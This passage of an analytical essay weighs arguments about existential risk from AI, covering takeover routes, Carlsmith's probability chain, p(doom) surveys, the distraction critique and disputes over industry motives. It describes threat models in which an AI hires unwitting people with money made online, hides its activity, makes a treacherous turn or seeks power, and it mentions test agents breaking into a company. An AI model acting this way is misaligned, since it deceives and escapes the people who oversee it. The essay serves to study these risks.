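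Like the off switch, their remedy could work, but somebody has to build it in time. Resilience is also much better suited to harms people can recover from than to a permanent loss of control.

### Power through other people

Many objections to premise 6 assume that the machine has no physical body. The philosopher Toby Ord answers them in *The Precipice* (2020) by pointing to Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan, who won power by getting millions of others to fight for them rather than through their own physical strength. He argues that a machine would not need robots as long as it could tempt or force people to act for it.

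Ord's reply refutes the cat-in-the-carrier objection and the idea that a program can do no harm because it has no body. It also fits Grace's view that power comes from society, since the dictators Ord cites gained power by taking over existing institutions. But many other clever and ruthless people have wanted to rule their countries and failed, so his examples show only that taking power this way is possible.

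Alongside their prediction about persuasion, Narayanan and Kapoor complain that tests of AI persuasion ask people to give up very little, such as a £20 bonus that goes to charity, and so are weak evidence of whether a machine could talk someone into doing something dangerous. The criticism is fair, but a would-be ruler rarely has to persuade supporters to act against their own interests. He pays them, or promises them a share of what he takes. A machine that made money on the internet could hire people who thought they were working for an ordinary company, and none of them would need to know what their work was for.

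### Could it kill everyone?

Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon (2025) tested the last step separately in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the research organization RAND. They began with the skeptical hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate changes to the climate.

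The numbers are on the skeptics' side at first. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of eight billion people would still leave 800,000 alive. The researchers thought nuclear war was unlikely to kill everybody. They could not show that AI would definitely be able to cause extinction by any of the three routes, but they could not rule it out either. They concluded that an AI would need four things:

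- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to get help from people and hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running after people were gone

This list is a serious problem for any account of extinction happening quickly or by accident. The last item is especially hard to satisfy, because a machine that killed the people who run power stations and make chips would soon stop working unless other machines could do those people's jobs.

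However, the study treats extinction as a goal that a machine pursues while people can still resist. In the paperclip story, people die out after the machine has taken control, because it uses the land and materials they need. By then it has no need to aim at killing anyone, just as settlers did not need a plan to exterminate emus, and it can take as long as it likes. To rule out this kind of extinction, a skeptic has to show that the machine could never take control, not just that a disease or a war would fail to reach every village.

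Misuse is easier to test. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. About 5 percent of those with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7 percent of those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This result supports Kelly's distinction between knowing and doing, and Kapoor and Narayanan's point that biological attacks depend on materials, equipment and practical skill.

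The trial does not rule out that AI helps. So few people in either group finished that it could easily have missed a modest effect, and the group with AI did slightly better on most of the individual tasks. The models dated from mid-2025 and are now well behind the best. The trial also tested beginners, and a trained biologist who already has the practical skill might benefit far more from a model that supplies missing knowledge. A project with several such biologists would be more dangerous than one with even a large group of novices.

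### If people are the danger

Some skeptics argue that AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human weaknesses, such as carelessness, greed or poor judgment by designers, users and regulators. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this view as the Argument from Human Frailty. According to the argument, societies already have good reasons to reduce those weaknesses, and doing so will also reduce the risk from AI, so there is little need to spend much on studying superintelligence or takeover. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey expressed the general attitude when he blamed many of the risks on "the natural stupidity of believing the hype".

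The authors agree that many serious risks would shrink if people behaved better, but reject the conclusion. People can't prevent the relevant kind of carelessness unless they know what it looks like. For example, an engineer who has never heard of a treacherous turn won't test for one. Learning to recognize such carelessness may require studying the scenarios dismissed in the argument.

They also doubt that human frailty is always necessary for a disaster. Researchers who never meet might each take a reasonable step that is dangerous only in combination with the others. A defender can reply that failing to coordinate is a human weakness too, but by that standard every disaster involving technology comes from human weakness, and the argument is no longer specific to AI.

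Finally, people may be unable to overcome their weaknesses well enough to deal with a dangerous AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, both pioneers of AI, disagree so completely about the danger that at least one of them must be badly wrong. If experts can't agree on whether a danger exists, it would be unwise to rely on human judgment to deal with it at the last moment, particularly if there is only one chance.

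The argument is more useful as advice about where to look for remedies, because governments can fine a company that releases a machine without proper tests, and no such incentive would improve the machine's own values. But the argument doesn't show that the machine would be weak. If a careless company builds a superintelligence that it can't control, the danger to everyone else is just as great even though the company is to blame.

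### Losing control without dying

The strongest of these objections do not apply to disempowerment. If the 800,000 people in scattered villages survived, a prediction of extinction would be wrong, but the survivors would not be in charge of anything. To take control, machines would not need to aim to kill anyone, or to run the years of experiments that Kelly says inventing a weapon would require. They would not even need to win a contest if people handed over control one job at a time.

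The objections from Grace and from Narayanan and Kapoor are harder to answer. They argue that machines have power only where people grant it, and people can refuse. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep control, since badly supervised AI makes expensive mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor do worry about a gradual buildup of harm, including inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of democracy, but they consider it unlikely to become existential. Grace is less confident about the long run. She allows that machines might take power if they do most of the world's thinking after several decades, though people would by then have had a lot of practice at preventing it.

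Companies have less financial reason to keep people checking machines as the machines improve. A bank saves money by employing people to check an unreliable system, but once the system makes fewer mistakes than they do, they become an expense. A bank that keeps them may then lose customers to one that doesn't. Human oversight can disappear this way through decisions that are each sensible for the company making them, without any collective decision to remove it.

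Even so, Sienicki and Sienicki are right that delegation alone does not disempower people. Passengers, for example, give a pilot control only temporarily. In the past, people could usually take power back realistically, because rulers needed their subjects to grow food, run the railways and carry the guns, and could not govern for long if enough of them refused. If machines did all of this work, a strike or a mutiny would have very little force.

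## Whether the subject distracts from present harms

Even if all six premises are true, the subject could still be getting too much attention. Some of its fiercest critics say that talk of extinction takes attention, money and political power away from people whom AI already harms. That criticism could be entirely correct, but it would not make catastrophe any less likely.

### The harms they name

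*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, warned well before ChatGPT that ever larger language models would use a great deal of energy and repeat the prejudices in their training text. (Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's AI ethics team with Gebru, is a different person from Melanie Mitchell.) When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, the four replied that the harms come from what companies are doing now. They named the exploitation of workers, massive data theft, the flood of synthetic text and images, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

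The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded, says that companies train AI on the work of artists and writers without consent or pay, and hire refugees and gig workers to prepare data under exploitative conditions. It says refugees and gig workers are also among the first to face automated weapons and surveillance. Gebru told TIME that many people want to imagine a sentient machine with no humans involved, and called this "part of a concerted effort to hide what's going on". That picture leaves out the company that underpays the workers and sells the product.

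Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna take this further in their book *The AI Con* (2025). They argue that people who predict doom advertise AI just as people who promise utopia do, because both groups tell the public that the machines are, or soon will be, enormously powerful.

Anthropic's filing for its share sale in November 2026 gives this some support. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the filing describes a "virtuous cycle", in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, as a potential competitive advantage. Evan Hubinger fears that the same process could lead to extinction. But investors are attracted by Claude's ability, which the company could have advertised without mentioning extinction.

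### The critique of longtermism

Longtermism is the view that protecting the distant future is one of the most important moral tasks of the present, because most of the people who will ever live may not have been born yet. Nick Bostrom quantified this idea in a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. If the future could hold 10¹⁶ human lives, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would save 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives on average, or 100 million. By this arithmetic, even a tiny reduction in existential risk would outweigh almost any present harm.

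Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres see longtermism as one of seven related movements, which they call TESCREAL. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, as DAIR's *TESCREAL* explains. Some of these movements hope to improve the human body or settle space, and others try to calculate how to do the most good. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres argue that much of the drive to build AGI rests on ideas from the 20th-century Anglo-American eugenics movement. They say that racism, contempt for disabled people and other eugenicist attitudes remain widespread among the people building AGI, and that these people use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability.

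An idea's origins can help explain whose interests its supporters overlook, but they can't show that the idea is false. Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher founded much of modern statistics, and their methods work even though all three were eugenicists.

The case for worrying about AI also doesn't depend on longtermism. A 1 percent chance of killing the eight billion people now alive means 80 million deaths on average, without counting anyone yet to be born. Bostrom himself considers only people alive today in his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence. Rejecting longtermism does matter if the danger is extremely improbable, because then only the vast number of future lives could justify putting it ahead of problems such as wrongful arrests or exploited workers.

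Gebru and Torres recommend that researchers stop trying to build AGI and instead build systems for well-defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols. If everyone followed that advice, nobody would build the machine that Bostrom and Russell fear. The two camps disagree more about why people shouldn't build it than about whether they should.

### The Distraction Argument

Swoboda and colleagues set out what they call the Distraction Argument in two steps.

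1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they call for self-regulation, lets AI companies steer public debate toward future risks, and leads politicians to write laws for future AI.
2. If it has these four effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.

One of their sources is a 2023 editorial in *Nature*. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply, quotes its call to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". According to the editorial, such talk feeds a race between nations and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists decide what counts as a risk.

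For each alleged effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

| Alleged effect | Their main reply |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Funding for generative AI nearly octupled in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the worry |
| Executives dominate policy | They owe their prominence to money and power they already had, and executives in tobacco and energy used theirs to play risks down |
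| Companies steer debate toward the future | There is little evidence of this, and Google's chief executive publicly called biased output from its image generator "unacceptable" |
| Politicians write laws for future AI | In 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

They are right that nobody has shown causation. Hype and fear rose together after ChatGPT appeared, as they would have if neither had caused the other. But their evidence has the same weakness. They point out that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew, judging by Google searches and continued funding for organizations in the field. This shows that attention to present harms didn't collapse, but not how much more attention they would have received if nobody had been talking about extinction.

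They object to the second step on the grounds that attention isn't always zero-sum, since interest in one danger can lead people to others. This is true of newspaper readers, but less so of a grant budget or the agenda of a two-day meeting. They concede there may be some trade-offs, and that the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit emphasized existential risk. They find that natural for an international meeting, just as climate summits put global warming ahead of habitat loss. Gebru could answer that people chose the summit's subject, and that data workers weren't among them.

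How much work on existential risk competes with work on present harms depends on the remedy. California's proposal to make companies report critical incidents within 48 hours would help against both AI fraud now and an AI takeover later, but it would not improve data workers' wages. The line between present and future harm has also become less clear since 2023. OpenAI's test agents broke into a real company in July 2026, and people who want that company compensated now cite the same event as people who fear a superintelligence.

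### Testing it on newspaper readers

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested one link in the argument, that reading about catastrophe makes people less concerned about the harm AI is doing now. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom.

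Hoes and Gilardi assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and the control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

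Headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third could be due to chance given the number of comparisons. Participants still considered immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses more likely than existential ones.

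One result did point toward distraction. In the second study, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction. The third study, with 4,800 participants, found no such drop.

This is good evidence against the idea that reading a frightening article makes people worry less about other harms. It is weaker evidence about the effect of reading such articles for years, since participants read five headlines once. Participants also rated each kind of harm separately, so they could give both a nine without choosing between them. Most importantly, the experiments measured opinions, while critics such as Gebru are mainly concerned with what governments regulate and funders pay for. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*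 (2026), a review of the field, likewise concludes that the result counts against a simple effect on individuals but leaves open the effect on institutions. Hoes used more cautious wording than her paper's title when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

Extinction may not have been a very effective distraction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when the message is about nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They wrote that campaigns about existential risk had not produced lasting public action. Ten months later, Jacob Coxon's resignation message reached a very large audience, but it was also about the conduct of two named companies.

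### Ulterior reasons

Another objection is that people who warn of catastrophe are insincere. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means a company gets rules written in its favor, for instance so that smaller rivals can't afford to comply. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called this a convenient line for people who want AI to advance quickly, and judged that Clark and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were sincere.

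Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang made the most prominent version of the charge in September 2026. His company's chips power most advanced AI. In CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings*, he says there is a "0% chance" that 2030 will be the end of the world. That figure applies to one date, while Hubinger's estimate covers a decade. But Hong (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*, reports that in July Huang called the broader idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense".

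Huang said the warnings made no sense to him, so the people making them "must be doing it for ulterior reasons". He suggested that they were motivated by politics or wanted attention, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says there is '0% chance' AI destroys the world*. He also suspected that the executives calling for a slowdown wanted to limit their liability. "They're asking to be relieved of the laws we do have," he said (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). He wants courts to apply existing law on product liability and unauthorized computer access before anyone writes new rules.

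A company could use a new AI law to escape older, stricter ones. But public warnings are an odd way to reduce liability, because courts often ask whether a company could have foreseen the harm, and that is hard to deny if an executive publicly predicted it. Huang infers a hidden motive from his belief that the warnings are baseless, so he can't then use that motive as evidence that they are.

Nvidia has a motive too, because demand for its chips had made it worth $5.3 trillion and a slowdown could reduce that demand. When CBS asked why Americans should trust him, Huang said that Nvidia's success depends on the safe use of its products. Amodei could say the same about Anthropic. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reported that on September 10 Huang explained the talk about cybersecurity by saying that the industry was "getting ready to launch some products". On September 28 Nvidia launched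 its own product, a system for keeping AI agents under control, and said it could have stopped the July break-in. As Hong points out, more spending on security would also increase chip sales, so Nvidia might profit from some of the fear that Huang dismisses.

An older accusation is that researchers who worry about AI simply dislike technology. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, gave its 2015 Luddite Award to "alarmists" about AI. The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s to protect their livelihoods. Stuart Russell replied that "Luddite" is a strange label for a group that includes Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Bill Gates, who did so much to create modern technology. He added that nobody calls nuclear engineers Luddites for wanting to control the reaction in a reactor. His comparison fits people who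 want safer AI better than those who now want to ban superintelligence, though wanting a ban doesn't make someone wrong about the dangers.

### The statement against Anthropic

Suspicion of Anthropic's motives united unlikely allies in November 2026. The day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published what it called the MisAnthropic Statement, which declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). The statement's supporters also object that in February Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures were inadequate.

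The physicist Max Tegmark, who fears extinction, signed the statement, as did Steven Pinker, who doesn't, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. They could sign without agreeing about the danger because the complaint is that Anthropic's conduct doesn't match its words. A skeptic can conclude that the company never believed in the danger, while someone who thinks the danger is real can conclude that the company believes in it and is racing anyway. Anthropic has long argued that if others will build the technology regardless, it is better to have cautious developers at the front. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) rightly describes the statement as an accusation about the company's conduct, not a technical test of its models.

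The signers have interests as well. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI, one of Anthropic's rivals. But the statement weakens one version of the charge that talk of extinction serves the industry. The Center for AI Safety also published the 2023 statement on extinction, which a critic in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* dismissed as "self-serving hype". The executives who signed in 2023 may have had their own motives, but an organization that attacks a leading AI company shortly before its share sale is unlikely to be promoting the industry.

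### How much a motive matters

A motive can make testimony worthless as evidence without making the claim any less likely to be true. Suppose a company announces that its unreleased model can hide its plans. Before the announcement, an outsider put the chance of this at 10 percent, and the company would be 80 percent likely to make the announcement if it were true. How strongly the outsider should now believe the claim depends on how likely the company would be to make the same announcement if it were false.

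| Chance of the announcement if it is false | What the outsider should now believe |
|---|---|
| 20 percent | About 31 percent |
| 60 percent, because alarm is good for business | About 13 percent |
| 80 percent, because the company would say it either way | 10 percent, as before |

In the last row, the outsider learns nothing from the announcement, so the estimate stays at 10 percent. It would fall only if the company were more likely to make the claim when it was false than when it was true. Likewise, if Huang would call the danger nonsense whether or not it was real, his saying so is no reason to worry more or less.

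This matters most for claims that outsiders can't check. Anyone can work through Russell's example of the coffee robot, and whether the argument holds doesn't depend on who employs him. But a few companies hold much of the evidence about how fast AI is improving AI, so the public has to rely on people with something to gain or lose.

Testimony deserves more weight when the speaker sacrifices something to give it. Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic, which makes it more likely that he was sincere. It is much weaker evidence that he was right about extinction, since people also give up jobs for beliefs that turn out to be false.

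## Whether anyone can put a probability on it

A skeptic can accept that Jacob Coxon was sincere when he resigned and still think that what he fears is very improbable. Michael Shermer objected that the case for existential risk depends on a series of uncertain steps, and that all of them happening is less likely than any one of them. Estimating how much less likely requires numbers. People in the field call their estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe their "p(doom)".

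### Carlsmith's six steps

The philosopher Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the probability of one kind of disaster, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He divided this scenario into six steps and gave each a probability that assumes the earlier steps have come true. The steps overlap with the six premises of Bostrom and Russell's case, but they include the incentives to build such systems and don't require a sudden jump in ability.

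| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build systems that make plans, understand what power would do for them, and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
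| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5 percent.

Carlsmith gave the third step only 40 percent partly because he expects ordinary testing to expose many unsafe systems. He also expects "warning shots", smaller failures that alert people before a huge one, and the fourth step happens only if people respond to them badly. The fifth step is far from certain because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, falls far short of ending human control.

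Modest changes to the figures move the result a lot. Adding 10 percentage points to each of the first five raises it to 12 percent, and subtracting 10 from each lowers it to under 2 percent. When Carlsmith tried his own low and high figures, he got results from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. His central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. In May 2022 he put the risk above 10 percent. Someone who treats the first two steps as certain, based on the agents of 2026, also gets about 10 percent without changing the other four figures.

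Believers in the danger have two main replies to the argument from the chain, one of which is that the steps are not independent. Suppose AI is either hard or easy to control, with equal probability, and that three further steps each have an 80 percent chance in the hard case and 20 percent in the easy one. Each step then has a 50 percent chance overall, and multiplying them as if they were independent gives 12.5 percent. The correct probability that all three happen is the average of 0.8³ and 0.2³, which is 26 percent. Carlsmith's figures account for such links, since each is conditional on the earlier steps having come true. But he warns that people find it hard to imagine having learned that the earlier steps came true, and so may still set the later figures too low.

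The estimate also depends on the number of steps. Most people hesitate to give any uncertain claim more than 90 percent, so a critic who splits a story into 20 steps can bring its probability down to 12 percent without finding a weakness in any step. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. The opposite mistake is to lump steps together and overlook how many things have to go wrong. Carlsmith tried a version with three steps, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. He doesn't think this removes the bias, because he was already used to the longer version.

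The other reply is that a chain gives the probability of only one route to disaster, so a low result doesn't show that the overall risk is low. Carlsmith leaves out misuse by people, for example, and the gradual handover that worries Russell need not involve a machine that seeks power. Four unrelated routes at 5 percent each would together give a risk of about 19 percent. Real routes share causes, such as careless companies, so their total would probably be lower.

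Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, defends a low estimate in a different way. His best estimate is about 1.6 percent, and he stresses that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3 percent once one allows for uncertainty about each step. Suppose a disaster needs two steps, and each has a probability of either 90 percent or 10 percent, but nobody knows which. The four possible products are 81, 9, 9 and 1 percent. In three cases out of four the risk is below 10 percent, yet the average is 25 percent. Bates can fairly say that the risk is probably small, but the average is a better guide to whether to take the gamble, because it also counts the less likely case in which the risk is high.

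### What people say when asked

Individual estimates of p(doom) cover nearly the whole scale. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, from September 2026, lists Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99 percent, Elon Musk at around 20, Dario Amodei at 10 to 25, and Geoffrey Hinton at 10 to 20. Yann LeCun thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. These people don't all mean the same thing by "doom", and they often give no date. Jensen Huang's estimate of zero percent applied only to 2030. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess".

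Surveys at least ask many people the same question. AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the 2024 results as "coming soon" in October 2025, so the figures generally used date from October 2023. For that survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 replied. Each respondent saw one of three questions, chosen at random.

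| What is the probability of human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from... | Replies | Median | Said at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| future AI advances? | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| human inability to control future advanced AI systems? | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| future AI advances within the next 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more probable than all the ways combined. Yet the median estimate for loss of control was twice the median for AI catastrophe in general, probably because naming a mechanism made the disaster easier to picture.

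Researchers also assigned probabilities to five possible long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5 percent in 2023, the same as in 2016 and 2022, while the average fell from 14 percent in 2022 to 9 percent. Most thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one. Grace and colleagues asked a sample of them about other people's worries, and 55 percent attributed those worries largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Many researchers evidently think the public's fears are confused but still see a real chance of catastrophe.

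People often suspect that worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts checked this by looking only at respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and their median was also 5 percent. This is good evidence that activists did not produce the result, but it also means that some of the expert opinion behind the 5 percent comes from people who had barely considered the question.

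The form of a question can matter even more than its wording. In another study, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were lower by a factor of nearly a million after they read examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts points out that nobody has repeated the finding, and that a researcher who meant one in a million would round to 0 or 1 percent, not to 5. That is a fair defense of the median, but the graduates' answers still suggest that many people have no stable number in mind.

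The most elaborate attempt to get better estimates was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included specialists and superforecasters, and the organizers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive argument. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 percent, while the AI specialists' was 3 percent. The median was 2 percent among specialists in nuclear and biological risks, and 4.75 percent among a small group who study existential risk in general. These figures are not directly comparable with the AI Impacts medians, because the tournament figures exclude disempowerment and stop at 2100.

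In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) posed the first question in the table to 241 language models from 33 developers on November 6. The median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. For the human researchers, that range was 0 to 70 percent.

The 241 answers largely agree, but they are not independent. The models learned from much of the same writing, probably including reports of the AI Impacts surveys, and their developers then trained them in how to answer. In 18 percent of the explanations, the model referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. The agreement may therefore reflect these shared influences more than the actual risk. The more expensive models gave higher figures, around 13 percent compared with 7 percent for the cheapest. Kauk considers whether more capable models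 might be drawing on some knowledge of their own abilities, but says his results don't show this.

### Why they don't converge

Few participants in the 2022 tournament changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading one another. In a follow-up project published in 2024, the institute brought worried and skeptical forecasters together for months of structured discussion, but their estimates converged very little. Hickman (2024), who used to work at the institute, says in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that much of the disagreement came from fundamental differences in worldview. The two sides did agree about some of AI's harmful effects in the longer run.

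One explanation for the disagreement is that skeptics don't know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience, mostly academics, and found two clusters of opinion. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think future systems will have no goals of their own, people can always turn them off, and talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the other cluster see AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives for self-preservation and control.

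In the sample, 21 percent knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63 percent had at most heard of it. Of those who knew about "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that some skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

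The evidence for this is thin. People may read the literature because they are already worried. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship program that supported the survey, and they would know its vocabulary. The link was also weak in places. Familiarity with instrumental convergence accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in whether people thought the risks were overstated. Field then had participants read a short passage, in some cases by Stuart Russell, and their opinions hardly changed. One would expect a larger change if they had merely never met the argument. About 10 percent of the people he emailed took part, so the percentages may not hold for the field as a whole.

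The clusters also overlap. About 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that those risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both.

In *Why They Disagree* (2025, revised 2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to break interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into premises, then compared the premises of paired optimists and pessimists. On existential risk, about 40 percent of the basic disagreements were over what causes what, 26 percent over forecasts, 19 percent over current facts and only 11 percent over values. In one pairing, LeCun and Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and expects good AI systems to help people recover from failures, while Yampolskiy thinks there would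 be no second chance.

The guests on one podcast are not a random sample, and people may have reasons they don't mention. But the finding fits the results of the 2024 project, and it is mildly encouraging, because people can correct a forecast as events unfold more easily than they can change someone's values by arguing. Koçak and colleagues think that research can also narrow disagreements about causes. One exception is whether people could recover from the failure of a superintelligence, because if they couldn't, they would find out too late.

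### No precedent, no theory, no record

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the scatter in the estimates is what one should expect when people guess. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they say that a forecaster can justify a number to a skeptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for AI existential risk.

An insurer can estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Extinction by AI has no such class. People have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

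Astronomers can also use theory to estimate the risk from asteroids. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilization, but thousands of smaller impacts show how frequency falls with size, and astronomers can use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. By contrast, no tested theory connects the features of an AI system to the chance of losing control of it.

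The remaining reason to trust a forecast is the forecaster's record. A person who has called many elections correctly has earned some trust about the next one, but not about an alien landing. Narayanan and Kapoor add that past results can't show whether somebody exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of everything and another who gives the same probabilities but never goes below 1 percent. It would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the first would score better under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, because the two differ only slightly and only on the rarest events. A person who says 1 percent when the true probability is one in a million can therefore have an excellent record.

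The scoring of forecasts can reward exaggeration. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster does better to guess high. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who already fear AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting.

Forecasters have a record on questions with nearer dates. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and specialists did about equally well overall. But participants underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Others have done better over shorter periods. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress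 in 2026* describes the combined forecast for 2025 as about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue growth.

Hickman argues that people should be slower to trust someone's claim that AI is all hype if the pace of progress keeps surprising that person. This is reasonable for the early steps of Carlsmith's chain, which concern what machines can do. It applies much less to his fifth step, in which a damaging failure grows into a permanent loss of power. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that anyone who insists on using such numbers should prefer the superforecasters', because trained forecasters tend to predict better than specialists. The later results weaken that advice, but they don't give the specialists' 3 percent a stronger basis.

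### A guess inside every policy

AI Impacts replies that governments can't avoid guessing, because a decision to rush a technology or regulate it implies a guess about how much good and harm it will do. Suppose a safety rule would cost $100 billion and halve the risk of extinction, and a government rejects it as too expensive. If the government values each of eight billion lives at $1 million, the rule is worth its cost whenever the risk is above 1 in 40,000. By rejecting the rule, the government has acted as though the risk were lower than that, even if no official ever estimated it.

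Writing the number down makes mistakes easier to catch. Hickman imagines a skeptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, but who would raise this to one in a thousand after a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, which the skeptic gives a 1 percent chance of happening. But 1 percent of one in a thousand is already one in 100,000, so the skeptic's present estimate should be at least ten times higher. The mistake would be harder to notice if the skeptic said only that the risk is negligible now but would be worrying after a big attack.

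Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the calculation about the safety rule relies on another invented number, the assumption that the rule would halve the risk. This is a serious difficulty because officials need to know what difference a policy would make, and p(doom) doesn't measure that. One reader of their essay pointed out that the odds of an asteroid strike are clear enough if people do nothing, while AI has no such baseline because companies try to make their products controllable anyway. If a forecaster says 1 percent because she expects strict regulation, it would be a mistake to cite her estimate as a reason not to regulate strictly.

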